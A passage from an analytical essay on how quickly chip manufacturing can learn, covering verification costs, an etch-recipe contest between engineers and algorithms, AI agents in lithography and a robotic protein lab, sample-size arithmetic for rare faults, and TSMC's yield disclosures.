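Chip designs fail even though engineers know the logic, because there is far too much of it to check. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10^38, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take around 10^22 years. Engineers can instead prove mathematically that an adder is correct for every input. They can't do that for a whole processor running arbitrary software, so they simulate samples of its behaviour, which is slow. If a simulator runs 1,000 clock cycles a second and the finished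 chip runs two billion, simulating one second of the chip's operation takes 23 days. Special-purpose hardware can be perhaps a thousand times faster, but reproducing an hour of the chip's operation would still take 83 days.

The worst errors seem to arise when parts are combined. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail when the software, power management and real workload come together, even if every block of the chip passed its tests and the software started up correctly on simulated hardware. Different teams check these parts separately, and sometimes nobody has written down what one part assumes about another. Respondents named firmware, security, power and timing among the causes of revisions, although ordinary logic errors remain a major cause.

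As with the circuit-board machine whose designers tested it with tape instead of solder, the facts were available but nobody put them together. Most of what an engineer would need to predict a logic error is in the design files and the software before the chip exists, though electrical effects and unstated requirements are exceptions. Chip logic is therefore one of the best areas for replacing physical trials with better reasoning. A handful of chips on a test bench can reveal an error, so the 5% doesn't mean that designers need mass production. Most of the expense and delay comes from repeated revisions, since each one requires new masks and another wait for wafers. The overwhelming majority of people surveyed reported several attempts before production.

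The success rate is also a poor measure of how much engineers can foresee, because they keep attempting harder designs. The rate stayed fairly stable for most of two decades while chips grew enormously. Engineers in 2020 could presumably have got the chips of 2000 right the first time far more often than the original designers did.

### A contest to develop an etch

A chip design with working logic is useless unless the factory can make the chip, and theory is much weaker for manufacturing than for logic. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to see whether people or algorithms could develop one manufacturing step more cheaply. Most of the researchers worked at Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories.

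The step was a plasma etch, in which an electrically charged gas cuts a deep, narrow hole through a layer of glass-like silicon dioxide. Players chose a recipe of eleven settings, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. A simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, including its depth, its width and how much its sides bulged. A recipe won if all six measurements were within tolerance. When the researchers tried 35,000 recipes at random, about 0.003% of them won.

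Each recipe cost $1,000, about the cost of a real test wafer and its measurements, and each batch a further $1,000. The players were three senior engineers with over seven years' experience and three juniors with less than a year. They usually submitted about four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings in each. The seniors needed about half as much money as the juniors to make the same progress. The best senior reached the target for $105,000, using 84 recipes in 21 batches, whereas choosing recipes at random would have taken hundreds of times as many.

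The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for expensive experiments. It builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the result, then picks the next recipe by balancing the chance of a good result against what the trial would add to the model. Each of three algorithms played 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the expert. The researchers let one losing attempt run to the end, and it cost $739,000.

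The algorithms began with 32 random recipes because they had no prior information about plasma. An engineer knows that certain gases deposit a protective film and that oxygen removes it, and so avoids large regions of the search space without spending anything. With the algorithms, those regions could be ruled out only by paying to test recipes in them.

The rules also put them at a slight disadvantage. They submitted recipes one at a time, so each one after the random start cost $2,000, and they could afford only about 68 recipes before losing to the expert. But the attempt that ran to the end must have used nearly 400 recipes, so it would have lost even without the batch charge.

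The engineers had the opposite problem, improving quickly at first but slowing near the target, where correcting one measurement tended to spoil another. The researchers therefore had the expert start, then hand over the results so far and a narrower range for each setting to an algorithm, which finished the work. When the expert handed over very early, the algorithms still lost more often than they won. When the expert handed over too late, the money spent on extra recipes was mostly wasted. At the best handover point, the best algorithm brought the median cost down to $52,000, half what the expert had spent alone.

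The expert's knowledge narrowed the ranges enough that a random recipe succeeded 0.27% of the time, 90 times as often as in the full space. The chance of success in the full space was about one in 33,000, or roughly one in 2^15, so finding a recipe there takes as much information as the answers to about 15 yes-or-no questions. The expert's ranges supplied between six and seven of those answers. Some of this knowledge may have come from the expert's early experiments in the game, but much of it must have come from years of working with other etches.

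Halving the cost didn't necessarily halve the number of rounds. In a hypothetical split, if the expert spent $20,000 on four batches of four recipes before handing over to the algorithm, the algorithm's $32,000 would pay for 16 single-recipe batches. That makes 20 rounds in total, compared with 21 for the expert alone. A company in a hurry might do better to pay for larger batches.

All the etching in the contest was simulated. The researchers had adjusted the simulator until it qualitatively matched real experiments, which made it good enough to compare players but presumably not to replace the laboratory. If it had matched a real machine exactly, Lam could have tried tens of thousands of recipes on it and taken the best one straight to the factory. Kanarik and colleagues chose simulation partly because real wafers, instruments and machines vary in ways that would have made the players harder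 to compare, but engineers working on real machines have to cope with that variation.

The contest also covered only one step. An engineer can etch a test wafer, cut it open and look at the hole without putting the wafer through the rest of the factory, so a round takes much less time than the months needed to finish a chip. But a test of one step can't reveal a fault that appears only hundreds of steps later.

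### What newer systems have done

In 2023 the researchers deliberately gave the algorithms no prior knowledge, to see how they would perform from scratch. Language models start with a great deal of textbook knowledge, and other methods can learn from earlier data.

Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, claimed a large improvement on the same kind of etch. Their method found a recipe within tolerance in five iterations, which they compared with 84 for the senior engineer. But they had first trained a neural network to imitate the machine, and the five iterations don't include the data used to train it. The machine was itself simulated, using an artificial dataset that the researchers generated to resemble real recipes. If each training example had cost $1,000, as each of the engineer's trials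 did, the comparison might look very different. Still, the result suggests that a company with a good model of a machine can find new recipes on it very cheaply.

Language models have done well at lithography. The light that prints the circuit pattern blurs small shapes, so engineers distort the pattern on the mask to compensate. The recipe for these distortions can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a rule that fixes one spot may spoil another. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the manuals, tools for examining the layout and ten trials per case in a commercial lithography simulator. After each trial, the model wrote down what it had learned, including any evidence against its earlier conclusions, and read these notes before the next trial.

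The language model cut the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on ten samples of one chip layer, and from 22.1 to 15.7 on ten samples of another. It reduced the worst error by at least a tenth of a nanometre in every case, while Bayesian optimisation did so in only 30%. This partly reverses the result of the etching contest, although the optimiser could change only settings chosen in advance, while the language model could also write new rules. Textbook knowledge alone doesn't explain the gain, because other agents that could edit the recipe in the same ways achieved much less, and the final error on the first layer rose to 8.1 nanometres when the model couldn't update its notes.

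This work also involved no physical experiments. The model of the printing process stayed fixed, so the agent learned to perform well in the simulator. Engineers would still have to print test chips to find out where the simulator was wrong.

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a language model agent wrote recipes for a real machine that coats a surface with alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, each a tiny fraction of a micrometre thick. The mirror works only if each pair of layers has the right combined thickness, and the researchers decided beforehand to accept an error of up to 3%. Using the laboratory's calibration records, the agent missed the target thickness by 20%. After it corrected its settings using two measured results, the error fell to 2.26%, and a second correction brought it to 0.79%, with four specimens used in total.

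Four were enough because the theory is simple. The thickness of a pair of layers is

d = r₁t₁ + r₂t₂

where t₁ and t₂ are the times spent depositing each material, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which they build up. The agent chose the times, so only the two rates were unknown, and two specimens with different times are enough to solve for both. The rates had to come from measurements on that machine, because the records were incomplete and partly out of date. A cleverer agent might have been more suspicious of the records, but it couldn't have deduced the current rates from them. It would probably still have needed one or two specimens.

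Agents can also stop too soon. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) tested them on atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Longer doses grow more film per cycle until the surface is saturated, after which extra gas is wasted. The agents nearly always reported success, and the films grew at close to the maximum rate, but the dose times they settled on varied widely, even from the same starting conditions. Growth alone gives an agent little basis for choosing among doses that saturate the surface, though a needlessly long dose would slow every wafer in a factory.

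### Keeping a simulator true to the machine

A digital twin is a simulation that engineers keep adjusting with measurements from a particular machine or factory. If the twin is accurate, they can make mistakes on it instead of on the real thing.

*Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) shows how such an adjustment works. The Bosch process etches deep trenches in silicon by alternating between cutting and laying down a protective film. Engineers make a few real trenches, slice the wafer and measure their depth and wall angle under an electron microscope. They then run the simulator with the same process settings and compare the results. A language model uses the differences to propose changes to the simulator's hidden parameters, such as how fast the film builds up, with a short physical reason for each change. Once there are enough results, a fast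 statistical approximation of the simulator becomes reliable and helps in the search for better parameter values.

This reduces the number of wafers needed, but some are still required. The method finds a separate set of parameters for each recipe, and each set has to work for several conditions within that recipe. The simulator can therefore help an engineer interpolate between existing trenches. It is least reliable for substantially new recipes, where engineers would most like to use it, and these require cutting new trenches.

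A twin of a whole factory has a similar weakness. It can simulate how parts, robots and people move through the building, which can reveal a bottleneck or a collision before anyone installs the machines. But it contains only what someone has put into it. A twin of the factory with the yellow circuit boards would have predicted the camera's failure only if it had included the boards' colours and how colour affects the camera, and anyone who thought to include both would have had little need for the twin. Boeing's virtual assembly of the 787 similarly confirmed that the parts fitted together but did not prevent trouble in making them.

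### Thirty thousand mixtures

The largest recent test of AI in a physical laboratory comes from biotechnology, where Pisano found that laboratory work helped least. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of a method that makes proteins without growing live cells for each batch. A technician adds DNA to lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, along with a few dozen other ingredients, and the mixture produces the protein the DNA encodes.

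GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next ones. There were six rounds.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had only its own knowledge |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate, internet access, a rival team's paper, more detailed data |
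| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Experts' criteria for selecting designs |

The rows add up to 28,008 mixtures. The paper gives a total of 29,527, but its discussion gives 36,000 on over 580 plates. The robots made most of the mixtures four times, so the project needed well over 100,000 physical reactions.

The best mixture made a gram of a standard fluorescent protein for $422, compared with the previous record of $698 by Olsen and colleagues. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices, but the comparison in their table uses Olsen's published yield, not a new test of Olsen's mixture in the same laboratory. Some of the 40% saving could therefore come from differences between the laboratories.

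It is also unclear how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. About half comes from a higher yield, which rose from 2.4 to 3.0 grams per litre. The rest comes from a lower cost per litre, which fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. Lysate and DNA account for over 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture, and using less of them saved about $330 of the roughly $390 difference. But those amounts were part of the standard robot procedure, which Ginkgo's staff had written. People also improved the lysate and the DNA before round 3, when performance jumped. GPT-5 contributed mixtures of the other ingredients that gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA.

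GPT-5 did show some foresight. Before anyone gave it Olsen's paper, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients that were critical to Olsen's savings. It had identified the energy-carrying molecules in the mixture as a major expense and reasoned that the reaction might be able to make them from simpler ones. A chemist could have thought of this too, and Olsen's team did. But the suggestions didn't specify how much of each ingredient to add or which ones would interfere with the others.

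OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes much of the success to the number of experiments, since single results in biology are noisy. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, similarly credits running experiments around the clock more than being smarter than scientists. OpenAI and Ginkgo both have a commercial interest in this explanation, but the experiments were noisy. At first, repeats of the same mixture often varied by more than 40%, and the typical variation fell to 17% only after staff changed some of the stock solutions. Even then, reliably distinguishing two mixtures whose yields differ by 5% would take around 180 repeats of each. Varying many ingredients at once and analysing all the results together can reduce that number, but planning can't remove the noise itself.

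The laboratory's results didn't transfer perfectly even to slightly larger containers. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells where the robots did most of their testing, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid there. Another mixture did equally well in the tubes and more than twice as well in the wells. In both containers the sample was only 20 microlitres, less than a drop. Smith and colleagues also tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it made only six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. A company that wanted thousands of litres of a different protein would still have much of the work to do.

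Fewer than the roughly 30,000 mixtures tested might have been enough. Smith and colleagues don't report what a simpler algorithm would have achieved with the same robots, or what GPT-5 would have achieved with a tenth of the mixtures. When robots make experiments cheap, there is little reason to run fewer. The mirror agent had a formula with two unknowns and needed four specimens, but nobody has a formula for how dozens of ingredients interact in the contents of a broken cell.

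The number of rounds was small in both cases. GPT-5 needed six, because the robots could test thousands of mixtures at once. The six rounds took six months, although the reactions usually took only 20 hours. Most of that time must have gone into preparing materials, running thousands of samples through shared machines, and improving the procedure. Better automation could shorten all of these steps, but a round with this reaction would still take most of a day.

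## How many units it takes to find a defect

Ginkgo's robots had to repeat their reactions because chance differences between samples could hide a small improvement. Chip factories have the same problem, and some of their faults are so rare that a small trial will probably miss them. In both cases, we can calculate how many units a learner needs if it knows only which ones worked, and greater intelligence doesn't lower that number.

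### Waiting for a rare fault

Suppose a fault strikes each unit independently with probability p. One unit escapes with probability 1 − p, and n units all escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A fault that strikes one unit in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 units.

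For a chip maker, 30,000 units isn't many. A modern wafer is 300 millimetres across and holds about 640 chips of 1 square centimetre, so 47 wafers would be enough. An aircraft maker can't expect to build that many units. Boeing's Seattle plant built fewer than a quarter as many B-17s.

A fault that ruins one chip in 10,000 hardly affects yield by itself, but a thousand such faults together ruin about a tenth of the chips. A trial of 1,000 chips would reveal only about 10% of these faults, while a trial of 10,000 would reveal 63% and one of 30,000 would reveal 95%.

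This arithmetic can produce an experience curve by itself. Engineers who can't foresee any fault, but who diagnose and fix each one perfectly the first time it occurs, will remove the common faults almost at once and then have to wait for the rarer ones to appear. If there are about five times as many kinds of fault at each tenfold step down in frequency, the remaining losses fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Real faults may not be distributed this way, but where they are, even these engineers will follow a curve like Wright's, and they can improve faster only by predicting faults or making them appear sooner.

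### Telling 62% from 60%

Many of the losses in a working factory are common but small. An engineer may think that a change to the recipe will raise yield from 60% to 62%, and make some chips each way to find out. The number of chips needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two yields. The terms in square brackets measure how much luck affects the results. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, meaning that the engineer accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With yields of 60% and 62%, n comes to about 9,300 chips, or some 15 wafers for each version. Because the formula squares the difference, halving it to one percentage point raises the number to about 37,500.

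Fifteen wafers is optimistic, because the formula assumes that chips fail independently. In practice, one wafer may go through a machine just before a cleaning and another just after, and all the chips on a wafer then tend to do better or worse together. Testing more chips from the same wafer doesn't average out such differences, so the engineer needs more wafers. If wafer yields have a standard deviation σ, as a fraction of the average, and the change improves yield by a fraction δ, each version needs about

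2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² wafers

Going from 60% to 62% is a relative improvement of 3.3%. If wafers typically differ from the average by 10%, the engineer needs over 140 wafers for each version.

### Noise in five chip plants

Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, measured how much wafers vary, using yield data from four American plants of one company and from a foreign subcontractor. Engineers at such plants usually tested a change by splitting a batch of about 25 wafers just before the step being changed. Half the wafers got the new treatment, then rejoined the others for the rest of the process. Comparing the two halves cancels most of the differences between batches, but not the differences between wafers in the same batch.

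Bohn simulated these trials with ordinary production data. He repeatedly drew two groups of 12 wafers at random from one batch, as if one group had received a change with no effect, and recorded the difference in their average yields. Because these differences arose by chance, he could use them to estimate how often chance would hide a real improvement. He assumed that the engineer adopts the new method whenever its group has the higher average yield. For comparison, choosing by coin toss would miss half of all improvements.

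| Plant | Variation between wafers | Misses a 1% gain | Misses a 3% gain | Misses a 10% gain | Batches for a 90% chance of detecting a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after 3.5 years | 9% | 37.5% | 18.5% | 2.5% | about 40 |
| Subcontractor, starting up | 10% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 4% | 50 |
| A, after 1.5 years | 20% | 45.5% | 36% | 11.5% | 148 |
| B | 39% | 47% | 40.5% | 22.5% | 630 |

Factory managers told Bohn that after the first year, most improvements were worth between 0.5% and 3%. Plant B's trials were little better than chance at detecting gains of that size. After a year and a half, plant A would have needed seven weeks of a typical product's output to detect a single 1% gain. By the formula, distinguishing a 62% yield from a 60% yield at the usual standards takes about 125 wafers for each version at the plant with the least variable yields, and about 2,160 at plant B.

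These data are more than thirty years old. Chip factories have since automated much of the work operators did by hand, so the noise is probably lower now, though processes are also longer and features far smaller.

Plant A and the subcontractor make the most telling comparison because they made the same product by the same process. While still starting up, the subcontractor had half the noise that plant A had after a year and a half. The true gap was probably larger, because the engineer at plant A chose batches in which few wafers had been lost. Since the number of wafers needed grows roughly with the square of the noise, the subcontractor could learn the same thing from a quarter to a third as many wafers. The number of units needed to learn something therefore depends on how well people run the plant as well as on the technology.

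Noise also tends to be worst early in a ramp, when there is most to learn. Bohn therefore suggests that a new plant should at first prioritize repeatable results, even if this lowers yield somewhat. But noise doesn't always keep falling as a plant ages. At plant C, it fell by a third between the first year and the middle of the second, then rose, and didn't return to its earlier low until the end of the third year.

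### Learning more from each wafer

Good theory can be worth a great many wafers. At plant B, a trial picks the better of two methods only 59.5% of the time when they differ by 3%. An engineer who could pick correctly nine times out of ten from physics alone would do better to skip the trial. To become that reliable by experiment, plant B would need about 70 batches for each decision. A single batch would also add so little that even an engineer who was only fairly confident should usually ignore a result that went the other way. (The engineer does have to know how reliable their own predictions are, and only a record of past predictions can show that.)

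A better experimental design can test several changes on the same wafers. Testing seven changes one at a time, with 24 wafers each, takes 168 wafers. An engineer could instead make three wafers with each of eight recipes, chosen so that every change appears in four recipes and is balanced against all the others. Twelve wafers then have any given change and twelve don't, so the engineer can measure the effects of all seven changes with 24 wafers about as precisely as with 168.

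This works only if the changes don't affect one another much, and an engineer who understands the process can judge where they are likely to. Running eight recipes in one batch also gives operators more chances to make mistakes. One of Bohn's informants thought that his plant misprocessed up to a third of its special batches, a problem that reliable automation would mostly solve. On his visits, Bohn saw engineers use statistical methods rarely and erratically, which he attributed partly to ignorance and partly to noise so high that standard methods helped little.

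He also recommended measuring the causes of failure instead of the final yield. For example, suppose a chip fails if a certain line is more than three standard deviations wider or narrower than intended, and a machine drifts so that the average width shifts by one standard deviation. The failure rate rises from 0.3% to 2.3%. Detecting the drift by counting failures would take nearly 500 chips from before it and as many from after it, while measuring the line widths would take only 16 of each. Engineers can also measure the width right after the line is made, months before anyone can test the finished chip.

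Engineers can also predict a failure by measuring units that work, as with the car plant's plastic mouldings, if the failure is only the extreme end of a variation that all units share. But the estimate is rough for rare failures. Fifty measurements typically give the standard deviation to within about 10%. If they imply a failure rate of one in 10,000, a 10% error in either direction would make the true rate one in 2,800 or one in 55,000. The calculation also assumes that extreme cases follow the same bell curve as ordinary ones, which fifty units can't confirm.

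An engineer can sometimes find a defect, such as a particle or a gap in a wire, by cutting open one failed chip and examining it under an electron microscope. Semiconductor Engineering's *Unlocking The Value Of Yield* points out that this may not identify the cause, because a single root cause can produce defects in different places on different chips. Software that compares many failures can reveal what they have in common. Failures are plentiful when yield is low. At 60% yield, a wafer of 640 chips has about 256 of them. The shortage is then of people or tools that can interpret the failures, and a more intelligent system could help a great deal without another wafer.

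A designer can also make a fault matter less without running experiments to find its cause. If a processor has ten identical cores and each has a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, all ten will work on only 60% of the chips. If the company also sells chips with nine working cores, which perform slightly worse, it can sell 91% of the chips it makes.

None of these methods helps with a rare event that nobody has predicted, is unrelated to any variation the engineers measure, and is not tolerated by the design. For example, a robot arm might scratch a wafer only when one machine stops for maintenance just as another restarts. If that happens to one wafer in 10,000, it will probably not happen in the first thousand, however intelligent the people or software running the plant. They could run the line under harsh conditions to expose hidden weaknesses, but they can't know whether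 those conditions will make an unknown fault more common.

Better diagnosis still saves some units once the fault has occurred. If ordinary engineers need to see the fault three times before they recognise the pattern, they need about 63,000 units for a 95% chance of seeing it that often. Someone who could work out the cause from the first case would need 30,000, about half as many, but good theory or better measurements save far more.

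### Volume and engineering effort

Data from chip factories support the view that learning depends on more than the number of units produced. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve came from deliberate work to raise yields and was not an incidental result of making more chips. They also found that new processes drew engineers away from older ones and disrupted learning there. If learning depended on volume alone, it would have continued at the usual pace on the older lines as they made more chips.

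*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) describes an earlier version of this research. Factories could learn faster by assigning more engineers to the experiments and problem-solving needed to reduce "parametric" defects. Unlike defects caused by stray particles, these occur when a manufacturing step goes outside its physical tolerances, as in the example of the line that is too wide or too narrow, so measurement often makes them easier to find.

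There are two reasons for caution. Managers may send engineers to the processes that are easiest to improve, which would make the engineers look more effective than they are. And engineers' experiments use wafers, so extra engineers at a plant that made very few would soon have little to study.

The same research found that factories that began with many defects struggled to catch up with those that began with few, especially in the most advanced processes. Appleyard and her colleagues estimated what low yields cost the makers of eight 4-megabit memory chips. Before yield losses, a chip cost about $15 to make. One early entrant's low yields added almost $14 a chip compared with the best producer. Another company's process began so badly that the extra cost reached $1,466 a chip, which implies that only about one chip in a hundred worked. The gaps narrowed but hadn't closed after three years,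 even though the companies were making the same product.

Yet these companies lost more money by entering the market late than by starting with poor yields, because memory prices fell so quickly. So they had good reason to begin production before they understood their processes. If they had been willing to wait, they might have learned in the laboratory some of what they learned in the factory. An AI that could do the laboratory work faster would let them start with higher yields without entering the market late.

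Not all of the work could move to a laboratory. According to Appleyard and colleagues, the leading memory makers' development plants couldn't fully reproduce manufacturing conditions because their volumes were so much smaller than those in production. In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu (2004) describe learning in a ramp as closing the many gaps between a process's written recipe and how the process actually runs at large volume. Some of those gaps may not exist at lower volumes.

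Experiments compete with production for the same machines. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models this choice mathematically. Prices are high during a ramp, so lost output is expensive, but learning early is more valuable than learning late because an improvement benefits every later unit. For example, if a plant that makes 500 wafers a week gives up 500 wafers of output for experiments that raise yield by 3%, it gains the equivalent of 15 wafers a week and takes 33 weeks to recover the loss. If prices are falling, it takes longer. If the plant could get the same answer from 50 wafers, it would recover the loss in less than four weeks, and many experiments that plants now skip would be worth running.

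### TSMC's newest processes

Chip makers rarely publish yields, but TSMC, the world's largest contract chip maker, has disclosed some information about its two newest generations. The first, N2, builds its transistors from thin sheets of silicon instead of the upright fins used in earlier processes. In April 2025 TSMC showed a chart of defect density over time, without absolute values. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, N2 had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than the three previous generations had at the same point, despite the new transistor design.

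This suggests that TSMC learned a great deal about N2 before making it in volume. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because TSMC chooses when mass production begins and presumably waits until defects are low enough. Most generations will therefore look successful when compared from the start of mass production.

TSMC itself gave more credit to production. It said that larger volumes and a wider variety of products help it find and fix defects faster, and that N2 had attracted more new designs than its predecessors. Variety matters for the same reason as with the yellow circuit boards, since a new chip pattern can reveal a weakness that millions of copies of an old one would not. But TSMC sells manufacturing, so it has an interest in telling customers that its size makes it better.

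In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that N2 had entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025 "with good yield", but gave no figure. N2 made up 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. So if Wei's description is accurate, TSMC reached a good yield before making most of its N2 wafers to date. The company's profit margin fell slightly as N2 output grew, but that is weak evidence about yield, because a new process also requires expensive new machines.

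The next generation, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei reported that a test chip had reached a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory, which has about 268 million cells. If none can be repaired, a 90% yield means that only about one cell in 2.5 billion fails. Testing 29 of these memories would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Engineers can observe very rare faults without mass production because each test chip repeats the same small feature hundreds of millions of times.

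The same method works less well for a whole processor. Tom's Hardware cautions that the yield of a memory, whose pattern is highly repetitive, doesn't directly represent the yield of a commercial chip, which contains many different patterns. Yield also depends on the memory's size, which Wei didn't give. If the memory covers a tenth of a square centimetre, a 90% yield implies about one fatal flaw per square centimetre, and by the Poisson formula a chip of one square centimetre would have a yield of only 35%.

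Tom's Hardware thinks A14's early progress probably also owes something to what TSMC learned while developing and ramping up N2, because A14 uses the second version of the N2 transistor. SemiWiki reports that TSMC also uses generative AI to fine-tune its process settings, but TSMC hasn't said how many wafers this saves.

Wei said that developing a technology like A14, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". That period includes research and construction, so it doesn't show how long TSMC waits for enough wafers to find faults. At the 500 wafers a week that Bohn gives as typical for a single product, a plant would need less than a day to start the 47 wafers required to catch a one-in-10,000 fault, and then months to finish them.

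## Whether learning must happen one plant and one cycle at a time

Opening more chip plants would produce more wafers, but each wafer would still take as long to make. How fast an industry can learn therefore depends on how many production cycles must happen in sequence, and on whether every plant must repeat them.

### Units and rounds

In two years, ten identical plants make ten times as many units as one. At a learning rate of 20%, Wright's formula puts their final unit cost at less than half the single plant's. But if each learning cycle takes four months, each of the ten plants completes six cycles in that time, the same number as the single plant. The ten plants collect more data per cycle, which helps detect rare faults and small improvements, but they get no more chances to act on what they find.

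Rounds have to happen in sequence when the next change depends on the last result or when one fault hides another. If a robot's joints seize after an hour, testers can't learn from it what would have broken after a thousand hours.

Companies can sometimes learn in fewer rounds by testing more units at once. Suppose an engineer wants the lowest temperature at which a coating sticks, and has 1,000 settings to choose from. Testing one at a time and halving the range after each result takes ten rounds. Testing nine evenly spaced settings at once cuts the range to a tenth, so three rounds are enough, with 27 tests in total. The engineer could finish in a single round by testing nearly every setting. Each further reduction in rounds requires many more units. This is also an easy case, because there is only one setting to find and every test gives a clear result.

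When faults hide one another, parallel testing works only if someone can guess the later faults and their possible fixes. Suppose a process has four faults, each hidden by the one before and each with five plausible fixes. Testing all five fixes for one fault at a time takes four rounds. Engineers who could list all the fixes beforehand could instead test every combination at once, but they would need 5^4 = 625 versions of the process. If they understood the process well enough to narrow each fault to two fixes, they would need only 16 versions, which fit in a single batch of 25 wafers. Foresight can therefore save rounds without identifying the right fixes, as long as it produces a short list that includes them.

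### How much faster a round can go

Suppose a new chip process needs six successive rounds, each with 12 weeks of processing and 4 weeks of analysis. These numbers are illustrative, but the processing time is realistic for an advanced chip.

| What changes | Rounds | Weeks per round | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 16 | 96 |
| Analysis becomes instant | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| Foresight halves the number of rounds | 3 | 16 | 48 |
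| Both | 3 | 12 | 36 |

Instant analysis makes learning a third faster, which is the most that faster thinking can add. Halving the number of rounds doubles the speed of learning, even if analysis is as slow as before. An AI that did the engineers' present work very quickly would therefore help much less than one that chose better changes and so needed fewer rounds.

Engineers can also shorten the processing. To study a chip's wiring, they can make and test the wiring alone, without building the transistors underneath. If two of the last row's three rounds could be partial runs of three weeks each, the total would fall from 36 weeks to 18, less than a fifth of the original 96. But engineers would still need at least one complete run to see how the wiring and transistors affect each other.

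Wafers also spend much of their time in a plant waiting for machines. Managers can move a few urgent batches to the front of every queue, which delays the others, or buy spare machines to shorten all the queues. An AI with plenty of money could therefore shorten each round, but it would still have to wait while each machine did its work. Experiments on unrelated problems can also overlap, so a plant that starts one every week gets a result every week once the first has finished. An experiment has to wait the full sixteen weeks for the previous one only if it depends on that result.

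Production cycles can become much shorter as a factory improves. The first Liberty ships each took over six months from laying the keel to delivery, but by late 1943 a ship took about thirty days. A yard that found a better way to install the engines could therefore see the finished result several times sooner than at the start of the programme. Chip makers can't count on the same gain, because their processes have tended to get longer with each generation.

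### How much chip makers learn from their rivals

Running many plants at once is more useful if each plant can learn from the others. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) estimated how much memory chip makers learned from one another's production, using quarterly shipment data from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits.

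The firms' costs were secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from market shares. All the firms sold nearly identical chips at the same price, and in a standard model of such a market, the firms with lower costs sell more. They assumed that demand rises by 1.8% for each 1% fall in price, which makes the cost of an extra chip

cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8)

A firm with a fifth of the market then has a cost of 89% of the price, and a firm with a twentieth has 97%. (This cost is net of what the firm expects to save later thanks to the extra experience.)

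They then let a firm's experience include other firms' output at a discount:

experience = own output + α × (rest of its country) + γ × (rest of the world)

α and γ would both be zero if firms learned nothing from one another, and one if they learned as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, with a learning rate of about 20%. A firm learned over three times as much from making a chip as from a rival making one. It made no difference whether the rival was in the same country. This is surprising, since Silicon Valley's engineers were known for changing jobs and taking their knowledge with them.

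Rivals' production still mattered a great deal in total because there was so much of it. Suppose a firm has made 10 million of the world's 100 million chips of some type. With both discounts at 0.3, its experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 million chips, of which 27 million comes from other firms. If it learned everything its rivals knew, its experience would be 100 million chips, and at a 20% learning rate its costs would be about 27% lower. That saving is useful but much smaller than the tenfold difference in output would suggest, because the firm had already learned so much from its rivals.

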